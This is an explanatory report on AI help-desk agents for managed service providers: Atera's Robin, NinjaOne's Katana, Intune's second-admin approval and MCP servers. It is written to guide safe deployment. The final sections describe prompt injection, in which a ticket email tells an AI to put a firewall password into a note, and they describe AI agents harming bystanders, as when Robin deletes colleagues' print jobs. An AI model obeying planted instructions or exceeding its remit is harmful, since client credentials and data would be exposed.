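Robin chooses a script by its description, and Atera warns that a vague one may lead it to pick the script for the wrong request. Suppose an MSP has enabled a script called "Printer fix" that stops the spooler and deletes every waiting job. An employee complains that her pages come out in the wrong colours. The description fits her request, so Robin runs the script, but the colours are still wrong. If her colleagues print through her PC, the script also deletes their waiting documents.

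A better description would be "Deletes all waiting print jobs on this PC. Use only when the queue is stuck and a spooler restart has failed." That should help, but it only influences the model's choice. The MSP can also have the script look at the queue first and stop if no job has been waiting for ten minutes. This check works no matter why Robin picked the script. (Somebody could also write a message designed to steer the model, a danger that returns with Kaseya's and NinjaOne's MCP servers.)

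Playbooks depend on descriptions too. Since October 2026, Atera has checked each Playbook when a technician saves it and flagged any step that Robin can't carry out, such as one that names a technician who doesn't exist. A technician can still enable a flagged Playbook, and Robin will run it. A loosely worded approval step is probably more dangerous than a missing technician. If the instruction is to "generate an approval request and send it to someone", Robin may just email that person instead of creating a request that the Playbook waits for. The technician who wrote the step would then believe that a manager approves each case, when the manager only gets messages about them.

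Robin can also repeat a fix that other software has already made. An MSP may have a script that automatically clears a full disk and a Playbook that does the same when an employee complains. Atera cautions that the second run finds nothing to do and looks like a failure. This mostly wastes time when the problem is a full disk, but with the stuck printer, an agent that treats the result as a real failure might try a more drastic fix for a fault that no longer exists.

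A fix can be right for one client and wrong for another even when Robin diagnoses the fault correctly. One example of a successful ticket in Atera's *AI Center* involves a user who couldn't connect to the company's VPN, the encrypted link that remote staff use to reach the office network. Robin found a fault in the network adapter, guided the user through a repair and then reinstalled the VPN program. This is a good fix for a client that uses the standard settings. But if a client's engineers added their own connection details by hand, reinstalling the program may remove them, leaving the employee without the settings needed to connect.

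An MSP can write a separate Playbook for each client and, according to Atera's *AI Center* overview, can also set approved software for each client. The instructions for enabling a script describe choosing a target device but not a client. An MSP should therefore test whether a script enabled for one client's Playbook is also available to Robin for other clients. If it is, the script could first check the name of the Windows network and exit if it isn't the intended client's.

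Asking the employee to confirm an action prevents only some mistakes. She knows whether she has unsaved work, so she can answer "May I restart your computer now?" But she can't judge "May I rebuild the network configuration?", and most people who have been waiting to get back to work will click yes. She also can't consent on behalf of colleagues whose print jobs will disappear, or of a company whose accounts are on the domain controller. Atera suggests turning confirmation off for safe scripts, such as one that only checks a connection, which seems right because employees who rarely see the question are more likely to read it.

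Atera's assistant for technicians, AI Copilot, puts a better-informed person in that position. According to Atera's *AI Copilot's capabilities*, Copilot runs a script on a device after the technician confirms, handles one device at a time, and can do only what the technician's own role allows. An MSP could run a new script through Copilot first, then enable the script for Robin once technicians have seen it work on a few dozen machines.

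### What a text-message code proves

The code proves that whoever is in the chat can read messages sent to a particular phone number. How well this establishes their identity depends on where the number came from.

If the MSP entered the employee's phone number from the client's staff records, Atera sends the code to that number. An impostor would then have to get hold of the employee's phone, talk her into reading out the code, or take over her number through the phone company. These attacks all happen, but they take some effort, and the check is more than enough for restarting a print spooler.

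If there is no number on record, the employee types one in, so the code confirms only that the person at the keyboard has a phone. Someone at a colleague's unlocked PC could enter their own number, pass the check and have Robin make changes in the colleague's name. Atera saves the number to the employee's record and also uses the mobile number there for password resets by text message. Based on that description, the same person might also be able to receive the colleague's later password resets. An MSP can remove most of this risk by loading numbers from the client's staff records before it activates Robin.

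When a technician has assigned the device and Robin asks for no code, the evidence of who is making a request is the assignment plus whatever sign-in the employee used. This evidence is weaker on a shared machine, such as a reception PC, and Atera's *Assign an agent to a user* confirms that several people can be assigned the same device. An MSP would also want to know whether each action needs a fresh code, because a code entered months ago is poor evidence of who is typing now.

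An employee can prove her identity and still lack the authority to request a change, as when a trainee asks to join the group that can read the payroll. For requests like that, a Playbook can look up her manager in the company's directory and wait for the manager's approval. Identity also matters when an employee asks for information, because showing it to the wrong person can't be undone. For example, Atera suggests a Playbook that finds the Wi-Fi or machine password for an employee's site and gives it to her in the chat.

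### The guarantee and the 92%

Atera (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would waive all fees if Robin did not independently resolve half of a customer's first-tier and complex second-tier tickets within 90 days. First-tier tickets are simple requests that junior help desk staff handle, and second-tier tickets need more experience. In the same press release, however, Pekelman limited the promise to half of first-tier technical tickets. Because second-tier tickets are harder, the difference could decide whether a customer pays.

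Atera (2026) says in its own article that the offer is for "high-volume enterprise customers" and has "no fine print", but the guarantee does have separate terms. In those terms, published under the guarantee's name, Atera (2026) promises only that Robin will resolve at least one ticket within 72 hours. If it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is to end the Robin subscription, and it has 48 hours to give notice. The terms include neither the 50% nor the waiver of fees, and they take precedence over Atera's marketing where the two conflict. They seem to apply to the short trial that comes with the larger offer, and Atera may put the 50% into individual contracts. A customer who wants that promise would need to check that it is in the contract.

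A guarantee is also a price offer, not a measurement. It suggests that Atera expects to collect its fees often enough, but Atera could fail to meet the guarantee for a fair number of customers and still make money.

Atera provides even less evidence for the 92% figure. It gives no sample, period or method, and describes the figure in several ways. In the press release, Atera says Robin "is capable of" resolving 92% of technical issues over time. On the guarantee page, it says Robin has resolved 92% of issues, and on its savings calculator it labels the number "Tickets resolved by Robin". The share of technical issues Robin could resolve, the share of issues it has resolved and the share of all tickets it has resolved are different quantities, and it would be surprising if all three were 92%.

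Customers report widely varying results. Starlight Investments, a Toronto company with its own IT department, told CRN in 2025 that its help-desk tickets had fallen by 15% since it began using the product, and estimated that response times had fallen by about 20%. Atera claimed at the time that the product resolved up to 40% of first-tier issues. More recently, the technology chief of another customer, Repacorp, said in a testimonial on Atera's product page that Robin resolves 85% of its tickets. Robin has very likely improved since 2025, but these figures can't be used to calculate by how much, because they measure different things.

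Starlight's 15% fall in tickets and Atera's 92% resolution rate could both be true of the same month. If a help desk gets 1,000 requests, sends 163 of them to Robin, and Robin resolves 92% of those, 150 tickets disappear, which is 15% of the total. The fall in tickets is more useful for deciding how many staff a help desk needs. But an IT department can also cut its ticket count by leaving chats out of the ticket system, as Atera now does unless Robin escalates them. Starlight did not say how it counted tickets.

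### Resolved tickets and harmful actions

Atera defines "autonomous resolution" as the percentage of tickets that Robin opened and resolved from end to end. The definition doesn't specify when a ticket counts as resolved, which can depend on a setting. In February 2026 Atera introduced a choice of policies for cases where an employee doesn't reply. The conservative policy resolves a ticket only with clear confirmation, while the optimistic one also resolves it if the fix looks solid.

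In a hypothetical batch of 100 tickets under the 90-day guarantee, Robin fixes 42 and the employees confirm it, 13 employees stop responding after a fix that seemed to work, and technicians handle the other 45. If Robin escalates the 13 unconfirmed cases, its resolution rate is 42% and the customer pays nothing. If it marks them as resolved, the rate is 55% and the customer owes the full fee, even though Robin did the same work on the machines. Some of the employees who stopped responding were no doubt satisfied, while others had given up or borrowed a colleague's computer.

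Atera measures how many resolved tickets employees later reopen, and it warns customers that a rising reopen rate makes Robin's other results look better than they are. The measure misses anyone who files a new ticket or phones the help desk instead. A contract could count a ticket as resolved only if a check on the machine shows that the fault is gone and nobody reports the same fault on that machine within 30 days. It would also have to specify which tickets belong in the total and who sorts them into tiers. Otherwise, Atera might be able to raise the percentage without fixing anything more, by moving difficult tickets out of the guaranteed group.

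The hours Atera reports as saved need similar caution, because an AI model estimates them. In one of Atera's own examples, Robin gets credit for saving 10 minutes on a request for access to a file. The four steps listed add up to 12 minutes, and a technician carried out two of them.

None of these figures includes harmful actions. In the earlier example of the stuck print queue, Robin deletes every waiting job, the employee's next page prints, and she gives Robin five stars. Atera's statistics show a resolved ticket, a satisfied user, some minutes saved and no reopening. They don't show that a colleague's 80-page contract was also deleted from the queue. He may file his own ticket, but if Robin resolves it, the statistics will show only another resolved ticket.

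A harm rate also needs a different denominator. The resolution rate is a share of tickets, but any action can cause harm, including one that Robin takes before escalating a ticket. If Robin acts on 600 of 1,000 tickets and breaks something in 1% of those cases, six of the clients' employees are worse off, and the resolution rate could still be 92%. An experiment described in a later section measured such false remediation, but Atera publishes no such figure for Robin.

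An MSP could estimate one itself by drawing a random sample each month from the log of every action that changed a machine, successful or not. For each sampled action, a technician would compare the machine's state before and after and ask its users whether anything else stopped working. The MSP should count actions on domain controllers separately and check all of them, because a single bad one could matter more than a year of spooler restarts.

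## NinjaOne's Katana and Microsoft Intune: a person approves each change

Atera's Robin can repair an employee's computer without a technician. In October 2026, the RMM maker NinjaOne introduced a more cautious assistant, Katana AI, which diagnoses faults and proposes fixes but leaves the decision to a technician. Katana was still in Early Access in November. Microsoft offers a stricter check in Intune, its service for managing company devices, which can require a second administrator to approve what the first one requests. Both approaches depend on the reviewer noticing when a proposed change is wrong.

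### What Katana shows the technician

When a technician asks what is wrong with a PC, Katana checks its health scores, open alerts, failed patches and disk space, then ranks up to three likely causes with evidence for each. In a 9 November post, reproduced in Releasebot's *NinjaOne Release Notes* (2026), NinjaOne described this as one of ten "recipes" for common questions. Katana also lists what it didn't check, so the technician can see what else to look at before acting. NinjaOne doesn't mention print queues among the recipe's checks, so a technician dealing with a stuck printer would still want to look at the queue.

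Katana also recommends repairs and scripts, drawing on the device's history and the MSP's past fixes, according to Help Net Security's *NinjaOne combines Katana AI and MCP server to accelerate IT problem resolution*. (A later section covers the MCP server.)

NinjaOne set out Katana's controls in a post of 5 November. Katana has the same permissions as the technician or service account using it, so a technician who looks after three clients gets recommendations about only those three. If the MSP's existing permissions let every technician see every client, Katana can see every client too. Managers can choose which technicians have access to Katana, and a global "kill switch" turns it off for the whole organisation. NinjaOne describes the switch as ending access to Katana, so it presumably doesn't stop or undo a script that a technician has already approved.

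According to the same post, NinjaOne logs every recommendation and action, along with the person who made the decision. Who authorised a change is often the hardest thing to reconstruct afterwards. NinjaOne doesn't say whether the log also records the machine's state before the change.

NinjaOne is less clear about who starts the script. In the post of 5 November, a technician approves each script or fix before it runs, which suggests that Katana prepares the command and runs it once approved. Four days later, NinjaOne wrote that Katana "recommends scripts but never runs them", which suggests that the technician starts them. Either way, nothing changes on a client's machine until a person agrees. But a technician who has to open the script and choose the device will see the target and the inputs, while one who only clicks a button sees what Katana displays. An MSP trying out Katana should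 check whether it displays the full command.

NinjaOne does let a different AI act without approval. Its Patch Intelligence AI uses about 30 sources to judge whether a software update is causing problems elsewhere, and pauses a suspect update even when the MSP's own policy would install it. An administrator can still install the update manually. Automating the pause makes sense because releasing a paused update takes seconds, while removing a bad one from a thousand PCs may take days. But pausing a security update leaves machines open to attack in the meantime.

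### Automatic for routine fixes, approval for the rest

ControlUp, which sells software for monitoring and supporting employees' computers, lets IT departments allow automatic repair for routine faults and require approval for system-level changes. Its Pulse AI Resolve runs on the employee's device and has four tiers, according to Help Net Security's *ControlUp’s Pulse AI Resolve diagnoses and fixes IT issues within admin-defined controls*. The software applies an approved fix to a fault it recognises. If it finds no match, it assembles a fix from a library of more than 400 actions. Harder problems go to an AI agent that reasons through them within limits set by the IT department, and whatever remains goes to a person.

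ControlUp sells this mainly to companies with their own IT departments, but an MSP could divide the work the same way. It would have to set approval rules separately from the tiers, because higher tiers handle harder problems, while the need for approval depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A stuck print queue is easy to recognise, and the obvious fix is to delete everything in it, which can't be undone. A slow laptop may take a long investigation that ends with closing one program. If an MSP required approval only in the upper tiers, a person would review closing the program but not deleting the print jobs.

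ControlUp says on its product page, *Pulse AI Resolve*, that administrators can edit a proposed fix before it runs, decide which fixes employees can undo, and make employees confirm irreversible actions. The software does not act when the target is ambiguous. After each fix, it checks the device again and reports the fault as resolved, not resolved or a false positive. These are good features on paper, but ControlUp gives no error rates for them, and employee confirmation has the same weakness here as with Robin.

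IT staff can also run one fix on every affected device at once. That one approval could affect perhaps 2,000 machines, so the approver should spend longer on it than the few seconds they'd give a fix for one laptop.

### Intune's second signature

With Katana, one technician approves changes that software proposes, whereas with Intune's Multi Admin Approval, a second administrator approves changes that the first one requests. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, a company can require this second approval for app deployments, scripts for Windows devices, configuration and compliance policies, administrators' roles, and the commands that wipe, retire or delete a device.

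Suppose an administrator wants to use Intune to run a script on every PC in an office. She submits the script with a written justification. A member of the approval group reads the request and approves or rejects it, with optional notes. If it's approved, she has to return to the request and press "Complete" before Intune makes the change. The request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. Administrators can't approve their own requests, even if they belong to the approval group or have the highest privileges.

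Intune applies the approval rule to any account that tries to make a protected change. An AI agent using an administrator's account would have to wait for approval whatever its instructions, because the check is in the execution layer, not in the model. The MSP would have to keep AI agents' accounts out of the approval group, or one agent could approve another's request. Approvers need only permission to read the relevant type of setting, so an MSP can follow the principle of least privilege by appointing an approver who can't make the change.

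Requiring approval from a second account also protects against a stolen password. Katana's approval step doesn't, because a thief with a technician's password can approve its proposals. Microsoft presents Multi Admin Approval chiefly as protection against a compromised administrator's account, and an attack in March 2026 showed what an attacker can do with control of one administrative system.

### The attack on Stryker

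On 11 March 2026, attackers used Intune to wipe devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Stryker (2026) confirmed this five days later in a letter from its chief executive, which said the wipe had left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. The Record reported employees' accounts that every device with Intune installed had lost its data. The attackers claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, and MassDevice gave no other source for that figure. Check Point, a security company, linked the attack to Handala, an Iranian-aligned group, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

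The wipe disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. The shipping delays led hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed implants made for a particular patient. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first reported no sign of malware, but a correction on 23 March said investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other systems. By 9 April Stryker's factories were fully operational again and its ordering systems were back, but the company had concluded that the attack had a material impact on its operations.

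No AI agent took part, but the case matters to MSPs because a legitimate management tool did the damage by executing a command as designed. A device that receives a wipe command from its management system has no way to check whether an attacker, an administrator or a mistaken AI agent issued it.

In an alert a week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to give administrators' roles only the permissions they need, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and require a second account's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. CISA noted that the same principles apply to other endpoint management software, which would include an MSP's RMM.

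A second approval would stop an attacker who controls one administrator's account from wiping anything through the protected commands, but not an attacker who also controls an approver's account. CISA did not state whether Stryker had required approval for wipes before the attack. In March, an administrator pointed out on an event page run by Microsoft (2026) that no approval policy existed for an Autopilot reset, which returns a Windows PC to a fresh state and removes its user's files. He argued that resetting many PCs this way could do as much damage as wiping them.

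### When an AI advises the approver

A second administrator is supposed to assess a change before authorizing it. Reading somebody else's script takes time and skill, so Microsoft has added an AI to help. The Change Review Agent, in public preview, evaluates approval requests for scripts written in PowerShell, the usual command language for administering Windows. Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent* lists its three possible recommendations: approve, reject, or "Needs more info" when it can't fully assess the risk. Each recommendation comes with a summary of the script and the factors behind the assessment, but the administrator still makes the decision.

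How much the second approval helps depends on whether the administrator checks the script or just follows the AI's recommendation. Suppose 20 bad scripts arrive and the AI recommends rejecting 14 of them. If the administrator follows every recommendation, six bad scripts go through. If the administrator also reads each script and independently catches 70% of those the AI missed, about two go through. The second figure is a best case, because a script that misleads the AI may well mislead a person too, perhaps because a harmless-looking line does something unexpected.

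An approver who reads every script without help and also catches 70% of the bad ones lets six through too. In this example, an approver who always follows the AI is as safe as one working alone, and much faster. Safety improves only if the person and the AI check separately. Automation bias, the tendency to lean on a machine's advice, makes that less likely. If a recommendation to approve makes the reviewer relax and catch only 20% of the remaining errors, nearly five bad scripts go through.

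There is still a good case for using the AI. Some approvers can't read PowerShell well, and a plain summary may alert them to something they would have missed. The "Needs more info" label could also help them decide where to spend their time. To keep their own check separate from the AI's, approvers could open the request from Intune's ordinary approval page, write down a provisional decision, and only then look at the AI's recommendation. That makes each review slower, so an MSP might reserve it for scripts that will run on many machines.

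It would also be hard to find out later whether approvers were relying on the AI. Microsoft's logs for the agent don't include the details of its recommendations. According to Microsoft's overview, the agent also works under the identity of the administrator who set it up. The agent loses its authorisation after 90 days without use, and an administrator may then have to remove it, which deletes all its past suggestions, and set it up again. An approver can partly make up for the missing records by copying the recommendation into the request's notes field, along with the reason for following or rejecting it.

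### What 12.5 hours of review can catch

The same arithmetic applies to an MSP whose technicians review every repair. If its AI agent proposes 1,000 fixes a week and a technician spends 45 seconds on each, the review takes 12.5 hours a week. If 2% of the fixes are wrong and the technician catches 70% of those 20, 14 are stopped and six get through, or about 300 a year. The technician spends about 54 minutes reviewing for each mistake caught.

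The 70% catch rate is the least certain of these assumptions. On average, a technician reads 49 good proposals for every bad one, and there is a 13% chance that 100 in a row will all be good. A technician who approves every proposal without reading it is right 98% of the time and finishes the queue sooner. If habit lowers the catch rate from 70% to 30%, 14 wrong fixes reach clients each week, each still logged as approved by a named person.

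Reviewing an AI agent's proposals gets duller as the agent improves. If only 0.2% of the proposals are wrong, a technician reads for more than six hours between mistakes on average, and few people would still be reading closely by then. But clients are better off even if the reviewer catches nothing, because two wrong fixes a week would reach them instead of six. An MSP may prevent more errors by improving the agent or shortening its approved list than by asking technicians to concentrate harder.

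A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a technician who catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a good one approves 98.6% of all proposals. In a week of 1,000 proposals, that technician rejects only 14 more than one who approves everything without looking. A technician who rejected 14 good proposals at random would have the same approval rate as the careful one.

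An MSP needs to know how often its technicians catch wrong proposals. NinjaOne doesn't report a catch rate in its posts on Katana, and neither does Microsoft in its manual for the Change Review Agent. An MSP could measure its own by planting proposals it knows are wrong, such as a restart aimed at the wrong server, and having the execution layer block them if anyone approves. Twenty planted proposals would give only a rough estimate. If technicians caught 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, because technicians could catch obvious errors without reviewing carefully.

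### Which changes should wait for a person

Requiring approval also delays fixes. If a print spooler hangs at 3 a.m. and the fix needs approval, the night shift can't print until a technician wakes up or comes to work. Intune lengthens the delay because it doesn't notify approvers of new requests or requesters of status changes. Microsoft advises people with urgent requests to contact an approver themselves. In reply to the administrator's complaint about this on the event page, a Microsoft employee said the company was looking into notifications.

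ControlUp can send approval requests through Slack, and NinjaOne's phone app lets technicians run existing automations away from their desks. These channels shorten the wait but may worsen the inattention, since it is hard to read a 200-line script carefully on a phone while out. An approval can also become outdated. If an administrator approves a restart on Monday and the requester completes it on Wednesday, staff may by then be using the server for work that can't be interrupted.

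These drawbacks are a fair reason not to require approval for every change. It is better to require it only for changes that are hard to undo or affect many machines, and to spend more time reviewing each one. Microsoft recommends a similar rule for another of its products, an agent for cloud operations. Under that rule, the agent asks for approval on production systems, the ones people are using, and acts alone on test systems and trusted recurring tasks. GitLab, a platform for software developers, has a beta feature called *Agent tool governance* that sorts AI agents' tools by whether they read, write or delete data. The software checks the rule for a tool's category before an agent can use the tool.

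Suppose the MSP in the example decides that 100 of its 1,000 weekly proposals are serious because they are irreversible or affect many machines. A technician now spends five minutes on each one and catches 90% of the errors. The other 900 run without approval. If the error rate is 2% in both groups and a technician needs 15 minutes to fix a minor mistake, the two policies compare as follows.

| Each week | 45 seconds on all 1,000 | Five minutes on the 100 serious ones |
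|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 12.5 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Serious errors that get through | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Minor errors that get through | 5.4 | 18 |
| Time spent repairing minor errors | 1.4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Total time | 13.9 hours | 12.8 hours |

The MSP saves only about an hour of work, and its clients see more than three times as many minor errors. In return, serious errors fall from about 31 a year to about 10. That is probably a good trade if one of them can wipe a server. It becomes a bad one if minor errors take an hour each to repair, or if nobody notices them, so automatic repairs need a check afterwards that doesn't rely on the agent's own report. (Software could also learn from experience when to ask, which a later section takes up.)

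The MSP would have to classify each proposed action by whether it can be undone and how many machines and clients it could affect. GitLab's categories wouldn't be enough for client machines, because overwriting a settings file counts as a write even if no copy of the old one exists, and a change that is harmless on one PC can stop work at 40 companies when it runs everywhere. The execution layer would have to apply the classification, because an agent that misjudges a fix may also misjudge how serious it is.

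It would also have to count changes over time. If approval begins at 50 machines, an agent can change 49 in one batch and 49 in the next, for a total of 98 without anyone's approval. A running total per script and per client would prevent this. A few urgent changes need their own rule. Wiping a stolen laptop is irreversible, but waiting gives the thief more time with the data. An MSP could keep an approver on call and let a technician wipe one device without approval if nobody answers within ten minutes, with an immediate alert to a manager. Wiping a second device would still need approval.

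## Kaseya's and NinjaOne's MCP servers: letting an outside AI model act on client systems

Katana works inside NinjaOne's software, where NinjaOne decides what it can do. Many technicians also use a general AI model such as Anthropic's Claude, often by copying tickets and error messages into it. In autumn 2026, NinjaOne and Kaseya each released a way to connect such a model directly to their products. Both use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Anthropic explains that a service such as an RMM offers the model a list of tools through a connecting program called an MCP server.

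### One request, there and back

Suppose a technician types, "Nobody at Hill Street Dental can print. What's wrong?" The AI program already has a list of tools from the MCP server, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool that finds devices and writes a structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The AI program passes this message to the MCP server, which turns it into a request in the RMM's format and adds a credential, such as a key or token that identifies an account. The RMM checks what that account may do and returns the data. The model reads the result as text and chooses the next tool.

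A repair request takes the same route. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists an independently written NinjaOne server whose notes include an example of running a script. The example has three inputs: device number 123, the type "SCRIPT" and script number 456. The RMM starts the job, and the endpoint program on the device carries it out as it would for a technician.

That message contains neither the client's name nor the script's. If the AI program asks the technician to approve it in this form, she has to know that 123 is the reception PC at Hill Street and not a server at another client. An MSP should check whether the program looks up both names and displays them before the technician approves.

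### What the two companies released

On 17 November, Kaseya released MCP servers for Autotask, Datto RMM and IT Glue, which MSPs use to store client documentation. The servers are in early access, and customers get them through GitHub. Kaseya also supplied 17 "skills", prepared workflows for common tasks such as assessing a device's health or improving patch compliance. Fairfield reported that about 50 MSPs helped Kaseya decide which workflows to build first.

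In the statement published by ITWeb, Kaseya describes the servers mainly as a way to reach data, though it also promises that AI can act through them. At Inspired IT, the customer that leaves decisions to people, a scheduled run every Monday pulls data from Autotask and Datto RMM, prepares a page for each department's meeting and enters the previous week's staff utilisation in the company's scorecard. The AI writes without being asked each time, but only to the MSP's own business records.

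NinjaOne was more explicit in October that its server lets outside AI agents act directly in NinjaOne, under the role-based permissions that the MSP already manages, according to Help Net Security. NinjaOne's promise that a technician approves every script is about Katana, and the post containing that promise, reproduced by Releasebot, doesn't mention the MCP server. The developer of an independent server described on Glama found that a token could run scripts after a person had authorised it once in a browser. That suggests NinjaOne's programming interface doesn't require a new approval for each script, although NinjaOne's own server may require one.

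Neither company's announcement lists which tools only read and which ones write. N-able, a competitor that announced an MCP server in April (*N‑able Makes UEM AI-Native with MCP Server Launch*, 2026), publishes such a list for its N-sight RMM. *N-sight AI Connect* lists 23 tools that read and 13 that write.

| Area | Tools that only read | Tools that write |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and sites | List clients and sites, summarise the environment | Add a client or site |
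| Devices | List devices, hardware and software | None |
| Monitoring | List checks, failures and outages, read a check's output | Clear a check, add a note |
| Updates | List patches | Approve, ignore or retry a patch |
| Antivirus | List threats, scans and quarantined files | Start or cancel a scan, update definitions, release or remove a quarantined file |
| Backup and performance | List backup sessions and past performance | None |
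| Other | List directory users and licence counts | Run a scheduled task |

The write tools differ greatly in risk. Adding a note to a check is harmless, but releasing a quarantined file can put malware back on a machine. The risk of running a scheduled task depends on what the task does.

*Datto RMM MCP Server*, by the independent developer am3cramirez, offers 46 tools that cover Datto RMM's whole programming interface, including jobs and variables. This is roughly the most that a Datto server could do, and Kaseya's own server may do less. Neither server can get around the limits that Datto built into the interface, such as the block on deleting devices.

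### Whose permissions the model uses

An AI agent can act with a technician's permissions, which is easier to set up, or have its own account. According to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Claude inherits the permissions of the person who connects it, so a trainee can't use it to see records that only senior staff may see.

But a technician's permissions cover the whole job, and each question concerns only a small part of it. Suppose a technician looks after 40 clients with 50 devices each and asks about a slow server at one of them. The model needs access to at most 50 devices to answer, but it can reach all 2,000.

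Many small companies call their first domain controller DC01. If the technician writes "restart DC01" and the model searches every client system she can access, it may find a dozen machines with that name and pick the wrong one. The RMM allows the restart because she has permission to restart all of them. Staff at a client that never reported a problem may then be unable to sign in.

Read-only tools prevent the restart but not every mix-up. If the technician works on two clients in one conversation, details about the first may turn up in a reply to the second. Permissions can't prevent this, because she is allowed to see both clients' data. Starting a new conversation for each client removes most of the risk.

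A separate account can be much narrower. CloudBees' *Secure your MCP connection*, a guide from a maker of software-development tools, recommends choosing an account for the AI agent, giving it only the necessary roles and testing that the required operations work. An MSP could do something similar in Datto RMM, where each key for outside software belongs to a user. It shouldn't simply reuse an existing key. To connect Datto RMM to Kaseya's security monitoring service, for example, Kaseya tells customers to use an account with Administrator rights. (The next section describes what one agent did with a token that had too much power.)

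Using one agent account for all 40 clients still doesn't keep the clients separate. It could also expose client data to staff who aren't allowed to see it. Anthropic warns that a custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can access, so a trainee allowed to see only three clients could ask the agent about the other 37.

A safer arrangement applies both limits, allowing an action only if the technician and the agent's account both have permission for it. Red Hat's MCP server for its automation platform combines server-level and user-level permissions, and administrators can set it to read-only. An MSP would also have to limit access by client. It could create 40 agent accounts, one per client, but would then have 40 keys to protect. Or software between the model and the RMM could restrict each conversation to one client from the start and refuse requests about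 other clients' devices, so that "Restart DC01" would match only that client's machine.

The technician should select the client herself, or at least check the company on the ticket. If an agent like zofiQ's files the ticket under the wrong company, software that uses the ticket to identify the client will confine the model to the wrong client's systems.

The choice of account also determines what the log can show. In the test described on Glama, NinjaOne recorded the script as run by the person who had authorised the token. An investigator couldn't tell from that entry whether the person or a model had chosen to run the script. NinjaOne also offers a machine identity for software, but the developer tested it only for reading data.

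A log entry under the agent's own account would show that a model acted but not who had asked it to, so the log needs to name both the agent and the person. A separate account also lets the MSP shut off the agent while the technician keeps working. An MSP can't assume that every product it connects supports this, because Atlassian, which makes workplace software, still lists as "coming soon" agent identities that customers can audit and revoke independently.

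### Passwords next to a tool that runs commands

An MSP's documentation often includes its clients' passwords. An independent MCP server for IT Glue, listed on GitHub, has tools for documentation, passwords and configurations. Kaseya doesn't say in its announcement whether its own IT Glue server can return passwords, so an MSP should find out before connecting it.

The rest of the documentation can improve a model's diagnosis. In the earlier example of Atera's Robin reinstalling a VPN program, a note that engineers had entered the connection details by hand could have prevented the mistake, while the client's firewall password would not have helped with the repair.

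The password becomes more dangerous if the same model can run commands through Datto RMM. A model with only IT Glue could reveal the firewall's password, and one with only Datto RMM could run a script on a PC in the client's office. A model with both could put the password into a script and use the PC to change the firewall, even if the RMM doesn't manage the firewall. Datto's permissions might not stop this, because they govern the job on the PC, not what the script does with a password elsewhere. The firewall would record an ordinary sign-in by the MSP.

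Even if the model never uses a password it has seen, it may copy it into a ticket note or a script's output, and the conversation may be saved. The only remedy is to change the password. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, warns that its MCP server can give AI assistants sensitive information such as preshared keys, which are passwords that devices share to join a network. Automox (2026), which sells software for managing and updating devices, excluded operations that expose secrets from its MCP server. When a repair requires a password, the execution layer can insert it as the command runs, so the model handles only a label such as "Hill Street firewall".

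### Instructions hidden in a ticket

Outsiders write many of the tickets and emails that an MSP receives. A model reads these messages alongside the technician's request and can mistake text in them for instructions. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by planting instructions where a model will read them.

Suppose someone emails the help desk about a broken printer and includes an instruction for AI assistants to look up the firewall password and put it in a ticket note. Later, a technician asks the model to summarise the morning's tickets. If the model follows the planted instruction and the PSA emails new notes to the sender, the attacker receives the password, even though the model has run no commands on any machine and written only a note.

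Planted text can also come from a client's machine. When a model examines a stuck print queue, it may read the titles of the waiting documents, and anyone who can print can choose their document's title.

TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* reported that an AppOmni researcher had found AI agents from ServiceNow, a maker of IT service software, vulnerable to prompt injection when customers misconfigured them. According to the article, ServiceNow responded by updating its setup documentation.

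An MSP can tell the model to ignore instructions in tickets, which should help, but an attacker can keep trying. If the model resists 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The MSP therefore needs limits that still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

Narrow tools are one such limit. An attacker can do little with a tool that only restarts the print spooler, but a tool that runs any script in the MSP's library is as dangerous as the library's most harmful script. N-able's read-only server is a separate program, so an MSP that installs only that one gives the model no tools for making changes. Automox offers a read-only mode and keeps some risky tools off until the customer enables them. However, its server also shows the AI agent which setting would enable a blocked tool. This is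 convenient for technicians, but a misled agent could ask one of them to change the setting.

Someone also has to read a server's list of tools before connecting it. The tools listed for one device-management connector in Anthropic's directory include delete_device, create_global_api_key and decide_patch_approval. Judging by their names, an agent with all three could remove a device, create a credential and approve an update that was waiting for a person's decision.

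Developers can later add tools to a running server without resubmitting it, and Claude picks them up at the next connection, according to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*. An MSP can reduce the risk from added tools by running its own copy of the server, fixed at one version, or by having an administrator choose which tools are available, where the AI program allows it.

Limiting each conversation to one client also means that an attacker who manipulates the model through a ticket from Hill Street can't use it to reach the other 39 clients. N-able deliberately left out a tool for listing every device at once, and its server blocks repeated calls to three inventory tools within 30 seconds. These measures prevent runaway loops on large accounts, but they don't separate clients, because a model can list all the sites and go through them one by one.

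Hill Street itself still needs protection, and that requires checks outside the model. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind a gateway, a program that authenticates, authorises and logs requests and limits their rate. An MSP could set its gateway to withhold passwords in any conversation where the model has read an outsider's ticket, and to pause a script after five devices until a technician has checked the results.

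The gateway could also ask a person to confirm risky actions, as Remote.It's *Permissions & Safety* describes for the company's remote access service. The person needs to see the actual command and target, because a misled model may give a misleading description of them. Automox can display proposed fixes and previews of what a policy would affect inside AI programs that support such displays. Other programs receive the same information as structured data. If the model summarises that data, it could leave out a device the technician needed to know about.

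A gateway can check that a command is permitted and that the device belongs to the right client, but usually not whether the repair is a good idea. If a ticket contains a false claim that the printer's manufacturer recommends restarting the server at noon, the model may propose the restart, which is a permitted command on one of Hill Street's own machines. To catch the problem, the technician would have to know that the practice is full of patients at noon, or ask someone there.

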